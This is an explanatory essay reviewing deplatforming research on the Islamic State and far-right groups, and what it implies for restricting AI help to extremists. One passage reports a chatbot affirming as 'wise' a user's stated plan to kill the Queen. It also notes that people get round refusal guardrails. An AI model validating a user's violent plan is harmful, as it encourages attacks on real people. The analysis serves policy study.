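# What research on deplatforming implies for restricting AI help to extremist movements

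## Background to platform bans and limits on AI help

Deplatforming means removing a person, group, community or site from an online service. Major social media companies began removing jihadist accounts on a large scale in the mid-2010s and later turned to white supremacists and violent conspiracy movements. *Banned* (Mitts, 2021) reports that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook took down more than 20,000 groups and pages and Twitter took down more than 70,000 accounts. AI developers now face a related decision about whether their systems should help the same movements write, translate and recruit. Gating means restricting who can get what help from an AI system.

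Researchers have about a decade of data on platform bans and far less on limits on AI help, and findings about bans may not apply to AI limits because the two restrict different things. A banned group loses its audience, but its members can still make as much propaganda as before. When an AI company refuses to help a group, the group keeps its audience and has to find another way to make its propaganda.

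### What a movement gets from a platform, and from a model

Extremist groups use big platforms much as other political organisations do. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), a paper by two researchers at Facebook's parent company Meta, lists the purposes as organising, keeping existing members interested, recruiting, winning sympathy and shifting public opinion. The last three depend on strangers, and a mass platform has many of them. Reach, the number of people who see a group's material, is therefore the obvious thing to count.

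Platforms offer extremists more than reach. Amarasingam (2021), in *The Deplatforming Debate*, reviewed research on the Islamic State and the American alt-right and stressed how much extremists benefit socially and psychologically from contact with like-minded people. Some groups also use platforms for planning, where private messaging, anonymity and voice chat can matter as much as audience size. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), in *Whack-a-Mole No More*, made this point against research that treats a platform's audience as its whole value.

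A language model mainly supplies an extremist movement with labour and brings it no followers. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), a report by the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, lists translation, which is slow work for a person and quick for a model; artwork, which one propagandist can now produce without a graphic designer; and stories tailored to a particular town or grievance. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model can help propaganda campaigns avoid detection by wording every copy of a message differently. Investigators often catch such campaigns because the same text appears repeatedly under different names.

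Hall is not sure that terrorists will want AI-generated material. Al-Qaeda values authentic messages from senior leaders and may avoid machine-written ones. Large amounts of spam-like material could also put readers off.

In conversation, by contrast, the model deals directly with the person whose mind might change. Hall regards radicalisation by chatbot as the hardest problem, though there is very little evidence about it. In October 2023 a British court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for treason after he took a crossbow to the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot called Sarai that this was his purpose, and it replied that this was wise. When Hall wrote, he knew of no other case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan with its user, and his account of this case mentions no extremist group.

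### From production to violence

Propaganda leads to an attack through several steps. Someone produces the material, someone distributes it, and a person who sees it changes their attitudes, joins a group or a plot, and commits violence. Goldstein and colleagues described a similar chain for covert influence operations, which partly overlap with extremist propaganda. In their version, the propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience that believes it. AI developers control the first two, and platforms control the third.

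| Step | Where a platform ban acts | Where an AI restriction acts |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No direct effect | Main point of action |
| Distribution | Main point of action | Only through the amount and quality of material |
| Exposure | Fewer people come across the group | Directly, if the chatbot is itself the propagandist |
| Change of attitude | Less contact with members | Directly, in conversations with a chatbot |
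| Joining | Recruiters lose touch with prospects | Directly, if a chatbot does the recruiting |
| Violence | Members find it harder to coordinate | Directly, if the user wants help planning an attack |

Research has found only small links between media exposure and radicalisation. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) pooled 53 studies. In the four experiments, exposure to material that theory says should radicalise people moved their attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The 49 observational studies found larger effects. Active engagement with radical content online had a correlation of 0.22 with radical attitudes and 0.28 with actual involvement in violence. The second correlation amounts to about 8 per cent of shared variation, which is small but large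 compared with other known risk factors for radical violence. Most of these studies are of low quality, and they generally cannot establish which came first, because people who already lean towards violence go looking for violent material.

Not everyone takes the steps towards extremist violence in order. Moghaddam's "staircase" of 2005, an early and influential model of radicalisation, had people climb from a sense of injustice through moral approval of terrorism to membership and then killing. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, object that this presents the move from opinion to action as just another step. They treat radical opinion and radical action separately, partly because the psychiatrist Marc Sageman had collected cases of men who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and adopted the ideology afterwards. In a summary of their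 work from START, a US consortium for terrorism research, they estimate that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

The chain helps locate where a restriction acts, but it is poor at predicting the final effect. Suppose gating AI help halved a group's propaganda output. Violence would also halve only if every later step shrank in proportion, and the evidence on exposure gives little reason to expect that. The effect of a platform ban on violence is hard to predict for the same reason, though there is one fewer step between them. A ban can also disrupt contact and planning among people who are already persuaded.

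### The forms that restrictions take

A platform's mildest option is to delete a single post, which does not count as deplatforming because the author can still write another. A stronger measure is to ban the account. Jhaver (2021) describes how Twitter removed a banned influencer's tweets but left up other people's replies, and quickly banned influencers again if they tried to return under the same real name. Facebook has removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once, so that nobody remains to help returning members find each other. A platform can also close a whole community, such as a discussion forum, which shuts out even members who broke no rule.

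Companies that provide services to websites can also cut off an entire site. Squire's *Bad Gateway* (2023) uses "deplatforming" of websites to mean the removal of services, such as hosting, that a site needs to run. This happened in January 2021 to Parler, a social network popular on the American right. Google and Apple dropped it from their app stores, and then Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline (*The Limits of Deplatforming*, The Regulatory Review, 2023).

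AI companies have a comparable range of measures. A model refusing a request is most like a platform deleting a post, because it stops one piece of work and the user can reword the request or take it elsewhere. Hall judged that people could get round these guardrails, though it took them time. An account ban stops all of a user's requests on that service, but the company must first notice what the user is doing. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open another account, and they let a company reserve some kinds of help for vetted users.

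The remaining option is to withhold the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. Once a developer publishes that file, anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers. The developer cannot recall the file, ban users' accounts or inspect a log of their requests. Social media has no close parallel, since a platform can always remove a group later.

### Core and periphery, displacement and backlash

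Almost every study of bans distinguishes, in some form, a movement's core from its periphery. The core is the committed members who run the channels and will go to some trouble to stay in touch. The periphery is a wider, loosely attached audience. To measure the distinction, Thomas and Wahedi defined the core as the people Facebook removed, and the audience as everyone who, in the month before the removal, had engaged directly with those people or seen more than four pieces of their content. They divided this audience by how much of the material each person had viewed. They expected a ban to have the largest effect on those who had viewed the least, since someone who barely knows a group is unlikely to search for it.

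Displacement is the movement of a banned activity to another service, form or time. Groups change platforms, and individuals return to the old one under new names. The alternative they turn to is called a substitute. If an AI model refuses to help someone, the substitute may be another model or a person who can write. Partial displacement can still matter, but displacement does not necessarily cancel out the effect of a ban. A group that moves to a site with a tenth of the users has a smaller potential audience there.

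Backlash is a rise in hateful or extremist activity that the restriction itself causes. Mitts describes two ways this can happen: a feeling of rejection that sends people towards others like them, and a sense of injustice at what looks like political bias. Backlash is hard to tell from displacement. If a suspended Twitter user starts posting more hateful things on Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the far right, he may have become angrier, or he may be posting there what he would otherwise have posted on Twitter.

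### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing hateful activity before and after a ban can mislead, because platforms tend to act after events that also affect what people post. Suppose a platform removes the leaders of Group A in the same month as a riot that fills everyone's feed with hateful posts. A similar organisation, Group B, keeps its leaders. The invented figures below give the number of hateful posts that an average member of each group's audience sees in a week.

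| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience of Group A, which lost its leaders | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Audience of Group B, which kept them | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −3 |

Looking at Group A alone, one would conclude that the ban backfired. Comparing the two groups afterwards, 12 against 13, suggests a small benefit, but ignores the fact that they started in different places. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the treated group and subtracts the change in the untreated one:

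(12 − 10) − (13 − 8) = −3

The assumption is that, without the ban, the riot would have added five posts a week for Group A's audience too, taking it from 10 to 15. It reached only 12, so the estimated effect of the ban is a reduction of three posts a week. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the most popular design of its kind. Most of the complications they cover come from having more than two groups or more than two dates.

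This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which statisticians call parallel trends. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that nobody can test this assumption, because nobody can observe what Group A would have done if its leaders had stayed. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the ban, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. Thomas and Wahedi had a good comparison group because Facebook carried out its six removals on different dates, so they could use audiences not yet affected by a removal. The timing also helped, because it depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence. They needed a comparison group because the George Floyd protests began during the study and views of hateful content jumped.

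Mitts's working paper shows how much the choice of comparison group can change the result. She followed 745 Gab users whom Twitter suspended between September 2020 and February 2021, a period that included a presidential election and the Capitol attack. On a ten-point index, the average hatefulness of their Gab posts rose by 0.452, or 17 per cent, in the 90 days after suspension. But the average for Gab users whom Twitter had not suspended also rose, by 0.301 over comparable periods, and the difference of 0.151 is too small to distinguish from chance. When she instead compared the suspended users with people who had been about as hateful on Gab beforehand, the difference was 0.298, on the edge of statistical significance. Over 30 days the effect was clearer in both comparisons. Two-thirds of the apparent rise at 90 days therefore disappears with one reasonable comparison group and one-third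 with the other, and choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

Sometimes no good comparison group exists. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) decided against difference-in-differences because Twitter's purge after the Capitol attack affected everyone on Twitter to some degree. They modelled the trend before and after the purge and ran the same model on similar Reddit accounts, whose owners had been exposed to the same news.

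### What counts as success

Buntain and Snegovaya observe that scholars have reached no consensus on whether deplatforming works. This is partly because researchers measure different things.

The easiest outcome to measure is activity on the platform that imposed the ban. Suspended accounts can't post, so the better studies look at the users who remain. Activity on other sites is harder to measure because researchers must match accounts across sites or recruit a panel of users and record their browsing, as Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues did in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (2023). *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measures a broader outcome, which is how much attention people across the internet pay to the banned person.

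In some of the earlier studies that *No Easy Way Out* (2023) surveys, users who moved to a new site after a ban posted less but were more toxic. Whether such a ban succeeded depends on whether one worries more about the outsiders who no longer see the material or about the few who followed it to the new site.

Attitudes are harder to measure because platform data record what people post, not what they believe. Buntain and Snegovaya inferred political leaning from the news sites people linked to, which is a reasonable proxy for partisanship but a weak one for willingness to support violence. For AI systems, the quickest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Like activity on the banning platform, this measure misses what users do elsewhere. It therefore doesn't capture uplift, meaning how much more the user could have done with the model than with other available means.

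Violence is the outcome most people ultimately care about, and it is the hardest to study. Attacks are rare, and each has many contributing causes besides propaganda. A fall in hateful posts doesn't necessarily mean less violence, because it could come entirely from people who were never going to hurt anybody.

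## The Islamic State on Twitter and Telegram

In 2014 the Islamic State was easy to follow on Twitter. Fighters and official media outlets had accounts there, sympathisers ran many more, and Twitter's "who to follow" feature accurately suggested other supporters to anyone who found one. Conway and colleagues, in *Disrupting Daesh*, call 2013 and 2014 the group's "Golden Age" on the site. By 2017 they could find almost no community left.

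### Counting supporters in 2014

Berger and Morgan (2015), in *The ISIS Twitter Census*, made the first large count of Islamic State supporters' accounts on Twitter. They started with 454 accounts they had already identified as belonging to supporters, collected the 49,379 accounts those accounts followed, and coded samples by hand to see which network measures best identified other supporters. This gave them a sample of 20,000 accounts, about 93 per cent of which belonged to supporters. They then added more limited data on almost two million other accounts and estimated that supporters used at least 46,000 accounts in the autumn of 2014. They were much less sure of the upper limit, which they put at about 70,000 in their summary and 90,000 in the body of the paper.

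Few of these accounts had a large following, and the median was 177 followers. The group's reach came from somewhere between 500 and 2,000 very active users who posted in bursts, which pushed hashtags into Twitter's trending lists and exposed people to execution videos they hadn't looked for.

Twitter began suspending Islamic State supporters in large numbers in September 2014, just as Berger and Morgan started collecting data. They therefore had no data on the network before the suspensions, but they could compare the accounts Twitter suspended with those it didn't. By January, Twitter had suspended 678 of the 20,000 accounts in the sample, or 3.4 per cent. Those 678 had twice as many followers on average as the rest (1,995 against 969) and about nine times as many retweets. The percentage understates Twitter's effort, because many suspensions hit replacement accounts outside the sample.

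Over the same months, use of the group's main Arabic hashtag fell from about 40,000 tweets a day to fewer than 5,000, many of them from opponents. There is no comparison group, but fading interest is unlikely to explain such a large fall within five months while the group was prominent in the news.

### How repeated suspension works

Suspended users can open new accounts within minutes, and both Islamic State supporters and some counterterrorism professionals concluded that suspensions were futile. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, tested this claim on English-speaking supporters. They used a list of accounts kept by a supporter called Baqiya Shoutout to help others find each other. They checked it occasionally from June 2015 and almost daily from 21 August to 21 September. During that last month, the list usually contained more than 1,000 accounts,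 some of which did not belong to supporters.

In the last four weeks of daily checks, about 1.8 per cent of the accounts on the list disappeared each day. At that rate, if Twitter had picked accounts at random, each would have had about a 40 per cent chance of disappearing within a month. The average number of followers settled at around 350, whereas an active group of Twitter users would normally keep gaining followers.

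Berger and Perez then examined the four users who had been suspended and returned most often. All four lost followers and posted less over the period. Two of them later stayed online for several days without another suspension but did not come close to their old numbers. A returning user's new account starts with no followers, and the old followers have to notice that the user is back. Twitter also deletes a suspended user's past tweets.

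Software had made it very easy to open new accounts, but supporters knew that people still had to find and follow them. Baqiya Shoutout advised returning users to worry less about opening accounts easily and more about regaining their followers efficiently. Other supporters took over abandoned accounts, which they called "ghanima", or spoils of war. One self-described hacker claimed to have more than 52,000 accounts to give away.

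Berger and Perez studied only four users, chosen because Twitter had acted against them most heavily. They had no comparison group of similar users whom Twitter had left alone. Some of the decline may reflect discouragement or caution about what to post, though the effect on the group's reach is the same.

Berger and Morgan measured supporters' rebuilding in a larger sample by counting how often users named other accounts in the network without replying to them, mostly to promote replacements for suspended accounts. Among accounts with fewer than 20,000 followers, the average user sent 11.9 such mentions in the autumn of 2014 and 40.3 in February 2015. The average number received fell slightly, from 9.8 to 8.6, so all the extra promotion went to a few top accounts. Berger and Morgan estimated that rebuilding made up more than 8 per cent of supporters' online activity.

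Twitter then applied much more pressure. By its own count, it suspended about 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and the end of 2017. The Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017), which covers 1,782 English-language accounts from February 2016 on, describes the Islamic State's decline on the platform as real but uneven.

In early 2017, Conway and colleagues measured how long jihadist accounts lasted before Twitter suspended them. They used software and human checking to find 722 accounts that supported the Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban and the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham.

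| | Pro-Islamic State | Other jihadist |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 722 | 451 |
| Suspended within 5 days of creation | More than 25% | Less than 1% |
| Suspended within 70 days of creation | About 65% | Less than 20% |
| Of those eventually suspended, share gone within 60 days | 85% | 40% |

The median pro-Islamic State account had 14 followers, and the median for other jihadist accounts was 13 times higher. These other accounts are the closest thing to a control group in the Twitter studies, but a weak one, because Conway and colleagues gathered them as a convenience sample and had no earlier figures for them, which rules out a difference-in-differences estimate. Conway and colleagues also report a 92 per cent fall from Berger and Morgan's median of 177 followers for pro-Islamic State accounts. Part of that gap must come from method, since Berger and Morgan selected accounts partly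 for being well connected to other supporters. But the true 2017 figures may be worse for the Islamic State than those reported, because Twitter removed some accounts before the researchers could record them.

The Islamic State activity that remained on Twitter was mostly posting links to each day's official propaganda. On 3 April 2017 the team found 153 accounts posting these links, and only 35 per cent were still up by midnight the next day. Fifty of the accounts were throwaways with no followers, and fewer than a quarter of those were still up. Meanwhile, supporters made new accounts to share the next day's propaganda.

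The links led to 39 outside sites and a server that the group ran. About 30 per cent of the links from the three sample periods still worked on 12 April. Someone determined to find the material could do so, but the average Twitter user was much less likely to come across it.

### Telegram and the removals of November 2019

Telegram, a messaging app, introduced public broadcast channels in September 2015, and the Islamic State opened one within four days. According to *Mapping Terrorist Exploitation*, from the British security research centre CREST, the group had moved all its media distribution there by the end of the year, and thousands of supporters followed. Many were unhappy with the move. Berger and Perez quote one who complained that hardly anyone from the general public would ever enter a Telegram channel, and that the movement's main platforms should be where the public was. The official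 Arabic channel had just over 16,000 followers when Telegram blocked it after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

For the next four years Telegram removed many Islamic State channels, with little effect. It reported terminating an average of 70 a day in March 2017 and 422 a day in early 2018, but these numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many channels existed. *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019), from the research blog Online Jihad, argued that the removals had mainly deleted peripheral channels, which journalists and commentators relied on, while the core network carried on. *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that as of 2019 jihadists were using Telegram as a base for organised "raids" on larger platforms, where their content was still widely accessible.

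On 21 and 22 November 2019 Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated a much more effective operation. A few weeks later, an official from its internet referral unit told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (CTC) that the unit and Telegram had spent months mapping the people who mainly distributed propaganda. Europol cannot order removals, so it flagged material and Telegram decided what to do under its own rules. Belgian prosecutors led a parallel investigation, police seized servers, and Spain arrested a suspected propagandist.

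The BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* reported that Telegram removed 2,096 accounts and bots on 22 November 2019 and 2,959 the next day, compared with the usual 200 to 300 a day. Telegram had removed 3,276 on a single day in December 2018, with much less effect. The 2019 removals included the administrators of the Nashir News Agency, which distributed the group's official releases, and Telegram kept deleting the replacements.

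*How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (CREST, 2021), by Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, compares this 2019 operation with a weaker one that Europol ran in October 2018. It uses 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. After the 2018 operation, activity fell only modestly, and supporters posted more links to other sites. After the 2019 operation, original posts, forwarded posts and outside links all fell sharply and were still low when the paper was written.

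The new channels show the effect of sustained pressure. Supporters created 12 after the 2018 operation, which lasted an average of 302 days and averaged 4.6 posts a day. After the 2019 operation they created 105, which lasted an average of 14 days and averaged 56.8 posts a day. Multiplying those averages gives very roughly 1,400 posts per channel for the 2018 group and 800 for the 2019 group. Supporters made up for some of the lost time by posting more often, but their channels now had only about two weeks, on average, to attract readers.

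Amarasingam, Maher and Winter conclude that removals work when they are coordinated, sustained and combined with police work. Of these three conditions, the data best support the need for sustained removals. The arrests, server seizures and removals happened at the same time in 2019, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Islamic State supporters tried Twitter again, along with Rocket.Chat, TamTam, nandbox and Hoop Messenger, but none replaced Telegram. ISD, a research group that tracks extremism, calls the move to TamTam a failure in its *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*. *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* (Gluck, 2020) found that supporters were adapting so they could stay on Telegram.

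The Islamic State kept making propaganda after the operation. *The decimation of Isis on Telegram is big, but it has consequences* (2019), a Wired article republished by the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, noted no decline in the Islamic State's dispatches and photo reports in the week after the removals. But they had become far harder to find, even for supporters with good contacts.

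### The costs that critics name

Whittaker and Craanen (2025) accept in *The Unintended Consequences of the Removal of Terrorist Content* that bans reduced the Islamic State's reach and that platforms should take down much terrorist content. They are concerned about the people who stay in touch with the group anyway.

One worry is that bans gather supporters in places the group controls. A Telegram channel's owner decides who may join and post, which no supporter could do on Twitter. Berger and Morgan raised the same worry in 2015, comparing the effect to al-Qaeda training camps that cut recruits off from outside influence. They had some evidence that the network was turning inward. In autumn 2014, they started from 454 supporters and reached almost 50,000 accounts. In February 2015, they started from 550 and reached only about 27,000, because supporters were increasingly following the same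 people. But they also found evidence of the opposite. Among accounts that survived the suspensions, retweets by fellow supporters fell by 19 per cent and retweets by outsiders rose by 3 per cent.

Berger and Morgan answered their own worry by arguing that suspensions also protect people on the margins. They mention a man who attacked New York police officers with a hatchet and seemed only loosely engaged with the group's networks. Someone like that may never see the material if it stops turning up in ordinary searches. Researchers have measured the clustering, at least roughly, but Whittaker and Craanen concede that a causal link between clustering and violence is hard to establish.

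Whittaker and Craanen also argue that bans teach extremists to be careful. Would-be attackers are often reckless on open platforms. Lloyd Gunton, for example, asked his Instagram followers whether Cardiff was ready for "our terror", and police arrested him before he could attack. Whittaker and Craanen cite two studies in which terrorists who used social media were less likely to succeed in their plots, and a third in which attackers radicalised offline were three times as likely to succeed as those radicalised online.

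These findings are consistent with the argument but don't establish it. They compare different kinds of offender, and a person who announces an attack on Instagram has probably made other mistakes. Showing that bans improve offenders' security would require evidence that similar people became more careful after a ban. Secrecy also hurts a group's recruitment, since a hidden forum is hard to find. When supporters announced a new message board in December 2015 to escape Twitter's suspensions, it had 95 members, and three weeks later it had 102. Mitts treats this trade-off between audience and lenient rules as one that extremist groups face generally.

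Police and researchers most often object to bans on the grounds that they hide extremists from investigators. *Weighing the Value and Risks of Deplatforming* (Greer, 2020) gives the far-right example of Conor Climo, whose online conversations and support for the neo-Nazi Feuerkrieg Division led police to search his home, where they found bomb-making materials. Greer argues that Climo might have gone on plotting out of sight if he had been removed from every platform the police could read. The Wired article makes a similar point about Telegram, where investigators had thoroughly infiltrated Islamic State networks before the 2019 removals. Telegram suspended many analysts' accounts along with supporters' accounts, but the article still judges the operation a net benefit to security.

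There are two good replies to the objection that removing accounts deprives investigators of intelligence. Berger and Morgan found that the most useful intelligence tended to come from obscure accounts with few followers, while prominent accounts mostly repeated official material. A platform can therefore remove thousands of prominent accounts without investigators losing much, though Berger and Morgan warned that removing every supporter would be "a staggering loss of intelligence". The Europol official replied that disruption creates leads, because supporters' next moves were fairly easy to guess and, in the confusion, nobody could be sure who was running the new channels.

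The official has an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures, while the critics offer only individual cases. A proper test would compare the number of investigations that began with public posts before and after a ban, and neither side has done that. The critics' objection is still serious, and it is strongest against bans that remove every account, including the quiet ones.

### Why the Islamic State was an easy target

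Governments had designated the Islamic State a terrorist organisation, so companies that banned it faced little of the argument about political speech that surrounds other movements. The group also put logos on its output. Europol's unit starts from a media file released by a designated organisation, traces copies across the internet, and gives companies packages of logos and other visual markers to look for. The unit gives less weight to material made by ordinary fans. An AI company asked to translate a paragraph usually has no logo to help it identify the source.

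Companies were also unusually united against the Islamic State. Kuner (2019) reported in Euro Weekly News that nine of them, including Google, Twitter, Instagram, Dropbox and Telegram, took part in the November 2019 operation. When the group tried smaller services that year, many of those removed it too, according to CyberScoop, a security news site, citing Europol's annual review. When so many companies ban a group, it has few good substitutes. Companies were not this united even against other jihadists, whom Twitter was treating far more leniently in 2017.

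The Islamic State was also losing its territory during these years, and it probably lost some supporters and media staff as a result, whatever the platforms did. The long decline from 2014 to 2019 is therefore weaker evidence of the platforms' effect than the sudden drop in November 2019.

### Where jihadist networks operate now

In December 2025, Whittaker and Craanen described a network spread across Telegram, Rocket.Chat, Matrix and websites that terrorist groups run themselves. Anyone can run Rocket.Chat or Matrix on their own server, so no single company can remove a group from every server. Most of the surveys they draw on date from 2022 or earlier, so their account is a better guide to the kinds of service in use in 2026 than to the number of people on each.

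Online Jihad's *Understanding Salafi-Jihadi Communication* likewise places the core of the movement on Telegram, with many other platforms as entry points and backups, and argues that removing content and accounts is no longer a viable way to disrupt the movement. This is probably true of the core, which survived even the 2019 operation. The argument applies less to the movement's reach, where the suspensions had their clearest effect.

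After French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, in 2024, the company announced that it would cooperate with law enforcement over illegal content. ISD's *Telegram’s legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024) found that many neo-Nazi groups were starting to move to a decentralised, encrypted platform. One group with more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram had nearly 1,000 on the new platform.

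## Removing far-right leaders and organisations from Facebook and Twitter

Far-right groups gave platforms a harder choice than the Islamic State did, because many of them were legal and took part in ordinary politics. Britain First, an anti-Muslim group founded in 2011, called itself a patriotic political party and street movement. Facebook removed its page on 14 March 2018, after a court convicted its leaders, Paul Golding and Jayda Fransen, of hate crimes. The page had 1.8 million followers and more likes than any other British page about politics and society except the royal family's.

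### Britain First's move to Gab

Britain First opened an official page on Gab in May 2018. A year later it had 11,181 followers there, about 0.6 per cent of its former Facebook following. *Following the Whack-a-Mole* (Nouri, Lorenzo-Dus and Watkin, 2019) compared the 731 images the group posted on Facebook between January and April 2017 with the 264 it posted on Gab between May and August 2018. Its totals work out to about 1,700 reactions and 2,200 shares per image on Facebook, compared with 48 up-votes and 20 reposts per image on Gab. Some of the gap is because the Gab page was new, but having to start again is one of the effects of a ban.

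Relative to the number of followers, engagement was higher on Gab than on Facebook. Each image drew about four up-votes per thousand followers on Gab, compared with one reaction per thousand on Facebook. The comparison is rough because the follower counts are more recent than the images, but the result is what one would expect if mainly the keenest supporters moved. Images of Britain First's own members and activities also rose from 24 per cent of the total on Facebook to 66 per cent on Gab. Nouri, Lorenzo-Dus and Watkin (2021), in *Impacts of radical right groups' movements across social media platforms*, add that the group widened its attacks to Islam in general.

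There is no comparison group for Britain First, but a 99 per cent loss of followers is so large that one is hardly needed. Nearly all of the group's audience stayed on Facebook, however, and follower counts do not show what happened to them. They may have forgotten about Britain First or found similar material from someone else.

### Facebook's six removals

Thomas and Wahedi could study people in that position because, as Meta employees, they had records of what Facebook users saw as well as what they posted. Each of the six removals took out several hundred core members. The researchers sampled a random tenth of the audience for each removal, 26,359 people in all, and tracked them daily for 44 days. The 44 days ended before the sixth removal, so its audience serves as a comparison for the other five throughout.

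To follow people for longer, Thomas and Wahedi needed a comparison group that none of the removals would affect. They took a random sample of Facebook users, scored how closely each user's habits resembled those of the audiences, and kept people with similar interests and activity who weren't viewing the same content. With these extra groups, they could extend the panel to 73 days.

Before the removals, the average audience member saw 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day, as judged by Facebook's own classifier. Afterwards the number fell by nearly half a piece, or about a tenth. Part of this fall was automatic, because the removed leaders were no longer posting. But views of hateful content from everyone else fell too, so the audience was not simply replacing the leaders with other sources on Facebook. The amount of hateful content the audience posted also fell slightly, but they posted less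 of everything, so the hateful share of their posts did not change.

These averages combine opposite reactions. Thomas and Wahedi grouped the audience by how much of the removed members' content each person had viewed in the two weeks before the first removal. Those who had viewed the least then saw and posted less hateful content. The top quarter of viewers saw and posted more of it, and interacted more with the rest of the audience. In the 73-day panel this backlash had reversed, and even the heaviest viewers were seeing and posting less hateful content than they would have without the removals.

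The backlash is less certain than the average decline. It appears in all but one of the alternative statistical models. The reversal could also have come from the sixth removal, which only the longer panel includes. Thomas and Wahedi checked this by estimating the effect for each organisation separately, and the later figures were lower than the early ones for nearly all of them. The 73 days include the time before the removals, so the study doesn't measure effects after three months, let alone a year.

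Thomas and Wahedi worked for Meta, which had an interest in the findings and does not release the individual records that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. It is somewhat reassuring that they published an unflattering result, the backlash. A more serious problem is that they observed only Facebook. They argue that the closest followers had nowhere else to meet the organisation at first, because otherwise their activity on Facebook would have dropped immediately instead of rising.

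This is reasonable, but the same logic makes the later weeks ambiguous. A move to another service would show up as a decline on Facebook, so the eventual decline among the closest followers may mean that they had found the organisation again there. The decline among people who barely knew the group is much harder to explain this way, since they had little reason to look for it. Their decline is the best-supported part of the result and the part that matters most for recruitment.

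### The Proud Boys' followers on Twitter

On 10 August 2018 Twitter removed 133 accounts linked to the Proud Boys, an American far-right group known for street fighting. Two researchers had saved the accounts' follower lists less than a month earlier, and they compared the followers' tweets from the year before the ban with those from the year after. They excluded followers who had private accounts or whom Twitter later suspended, which left 9,728 active accounts and more than 12 million tweets.

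The researchers wanted to know whether the followers were still a cohesive group after the ban. Social psychologists commonly divide group cohesion into commitment to shared goals, contact between members and a feeling of belonging, and the researchers chose a measure for each. For contact they used network density, the number of links between people divided by the number of possible links. They then used a forecasting model to project each weekly measure forward from the year before the ban, and compared the forecasts with what followers actually did.

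| Part of cohesion | Weekly measure | After the ban, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Proud Boys hashtags, as a share of tweets with hashtags | Down 3.7 percentage points |
| Shared goals | Links to right-wing and conspiracy news sites, as a share of tweets with links | No clear change |
| Shared goals | Share of tweets containing hateful terms | Slightly down, but possibly by chance |
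| Contact | Density of retweets among followers | Sharply down |
| Contact | Density of retweets between followers and outsiders | Up |
| Contact | Followers posting the same hashtags or news sites as each other | No clear change |
| Belonging | Share of tweets containing the group's slogans and slang | No clear change |

These results are less encouraging than those from Facebook. A year after Twitter removed the official accounts, followers were retweeting each other less, but they were still sharing the same news sites and using the same slogans. The researchers concluded that the ban had disrupted the network without weakening people's attachment to the group. They also suggested that it might have increased the group's influence by pushing followers towards a wider audience.

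The suggestion about influence is weak. When followers retweeted outsiders, the most common subjects were Donald Trump, patriotism and complaints about the media. Someone who retweets an outsider passes that person's words to his own followers, which does not put Proud Boys material in front of anyone new. Thomas and Wahedi found similar behaviour on Facebook, where audience members directed a smaller share of their interactions at each other, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that the network was breaking up.

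The finding about attachment is more solid, though the measures are crude. The list of belonging phrases included "MAGA", the slogan of Trump's supporters generally, and the hashtag list included #maga and #fakenews. The researchers were therefore partly measuring support for a sitting president, which nobody would expect a ban on the Proud Boys to reduce. They also had no comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the ban's effect from that of other events that autumn. Prosecutors charged several members after a brawl in October 2018, and the founder, Gavin McInnes, resigned as leader in November.

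The Facebook and Twitter results are compatible given who was in each sample. The Twitter users had all chosen to follow a Proud Boys account, whereas a Facebook user could enter Thomas and Wahedi's sample by seeing five posts in a month. Most of the Twitter sample was probably closer to the core of the audience, where a ban should have the least effect.

### Attention to banned influencers

Much of the far right's audience gathers around individual broadcasters rather than organisations. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) studied three men whom Twitter banned between 2016 and 2018 or soon after: Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy site Infowars; Milo Yiannopoulos, a British commentator who incited harassment campaigns; and Owen Benjamin, a comedian who spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. Critics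 of bans often predict a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something makes it more famous.

On Twitter, by contrast, posts about Jones fell by 87 per cent, posts about Yiannopoulos by 90 per cent and posts about Benjamin by 98 per cent over the six months after each ban. Relative to similar accounts that Twitter had not banned, such as the Drudge Report, the falls were 64, 81 and 79 per cent. Some of the decline was close to automatic, because users could no longer reply to the banned men and people who had been demanding the bans stopped once they got them.

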